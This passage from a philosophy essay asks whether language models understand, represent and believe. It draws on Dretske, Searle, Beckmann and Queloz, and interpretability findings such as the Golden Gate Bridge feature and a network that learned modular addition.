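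Søgaard thinks the first two positions differ mainly in how they use the word "syntax". He argues against the second by pointing out that researchers can match the words of two languages without a dictionary, by comparing how their vectors are arranged. But this only requires words to be related to each other in similar ways in both languages, so it doesn't show that the vectors refer to anything in the world. He partly allows for this by calling the result *weak* referential semantics, which relates words to another representation of the world.

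Søgaard objects that the fourth position counts too much as understanding. Suppose two models have seen the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of the word "slams" and the other because of the word "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, although both models' words have the same history. However, Søgaard assumes that producing meaningful words and understanding them depend on the same abilities. A defender of the fourth position who separates the two can say that both models printed the English word "door", and that the words' history was never supposed to explain understanding.

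### Does meaning explain what the system does?

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, shows why understanding needs a separate argument. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions written in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The answers may be good Chinese, but the person doesn't understand them.

Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, proposes a condition that many machines fail. The fact that a machine's internal states have meanings must help to explain its behaviour. It isn't enough that the states have meanings and cause the behaviour. A pocket calculator has a state that stands for 7 and makes certain digits appear, but the circuit would produce the same digits if nobody had ever used it to represent numbers. Elsewhere, in a passage that Beckermann quotes, Dretske says something similar about a dog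 that detects marijuana. A state of the dog's brain means that marijuana is present and makes the dog wag its tail, but Dretske denies that the state's meaning explains the wagging.

This is a surprising claim about a trained dog because, on Dretske's own account of structuring causes, the fact that a state indicated marijuana could explain why training connected it to the dog's signal. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, identifies the assumption behind this part of his view, which is that a state's content can govern what a system does only if the system acquired that state by interacting with its environment. On that assumption, engineers could build a machine that would become intelligent, but not one that was intelligent when it left the factory.

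The reply is that acquiring a state is different from a state acquiring content. Engineers could install a state that gets its content later, from how it is used. For instance, they might give a robot a spare register and a rule for updating it, knowing that the register would come to represent the charger's position.

Language models seem to meet Dretske's condition at least for content about text, since training can strengthen a state's connections because of what that state indicates about the next word. They may also meet it for content about the world, depending on what the training rewarded. A newly copied model is a harder case because it has never interacted with anything. But its connections exist because of the original's training, so it seems reasonable to attribute the same contents to both models.

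### Grades of understanding

A system could meet Dretske's condition and still understand very little. Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three levels. Each level consists in grasping certain connections, and they look for evidence of all three in the mechanisms of trained networks.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an early Claude model, that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were all to inputs about the bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge.

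*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. It can also involve tracking changes, as the Othello network does with the board.

*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorised the examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the new ones right. The researchers had penalised large weights, which favoured a simpler method over memorised answers.

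The network had learned to treat numbers as angles, so that adding two numbers meant combining two rotations. It gives each possible answer *c* a score that is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *k* determines how fast that circle turns. Every term is 1 when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1, nearby answers score almost as well, so the network combines circles with different speeds. It used five, but two are enough to show how this works for 55 + 71.

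| Possible answer | Slow circle (k = 1) | Fast circle (k = 20) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast one barely distinguishes 13 from 30, but together they favour 13. This is good evidence that the network uses a general method and doesn't just look up answers, but not that it knows what the method is about. The same calculation would work for hours on a strange clock or for seats around a table, and nothing in the training favoured one over the other. A system can therefore understand how things are related without understanding which things they are.

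Larger models are often less tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism to estimate the total at about 92 and others to work out its last digit. Some critics think real understanding requires a few simple principles. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because their working memory is small, and that a model can manage with many shortcuts. I find this reply convincing as long as the shortcuts give the same answers as the rule. But Beckmann and Queloz also describe models in which other mechanisms can override the one that judges whether an argument is logically valid, when the argument's content is implausible. A model that contains the right rule but doesn't follow it in unfamiliar cases understands those cases poorly, at best.

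### Belief and consciousness

A state can represent a fact without being a belief. The level of CheY-P in a bacterium may represent that conditions are improving, but it does little except control the motors. A belief can combine with many other beliefs and desires, and it usually stays the same when a question about it is reworded. Millière and Buckner report that Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think language models have representations but consider it debatable whether these amount to beliefs, partly because the models' answers can vary with the wording of the prompt.

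Cappelen and Dever have more recently argued from behaviour instead. We naturally say that chatbots answer questions, and answering a question normally involves beliefs and intentions. So if we are right to say that chatbots answer, we are also right to say that they have beliefs and intentions. The first step is the weak point, because we also say that calculators give us answers without meaning that they have beliefs.

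Content doesn't imply consciousness either. Shea's theory, for example, is about unconscious states. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on features of living bodies. Others think that a machine could be conscious, but that the usual architecture of language models lacks feedback loops and a "global workspace" that shares information among parts of the system. Neither reason counts against the evidence that an activation represents whether a noun is singular or plural. In one survey, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more were more likely to do so, but this is evidence about how people react to fluent text.

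Whether understanding requires consciousness is a harder question. If understanding a sentence means being able to connect it with other things and apply it to new cases, studies of a model's mechanisms are directly relevant to whether the model understands. But someone who thinks understanding also involves a conscious experience of grasping the point can accept all of their results and still deny that the model understands.
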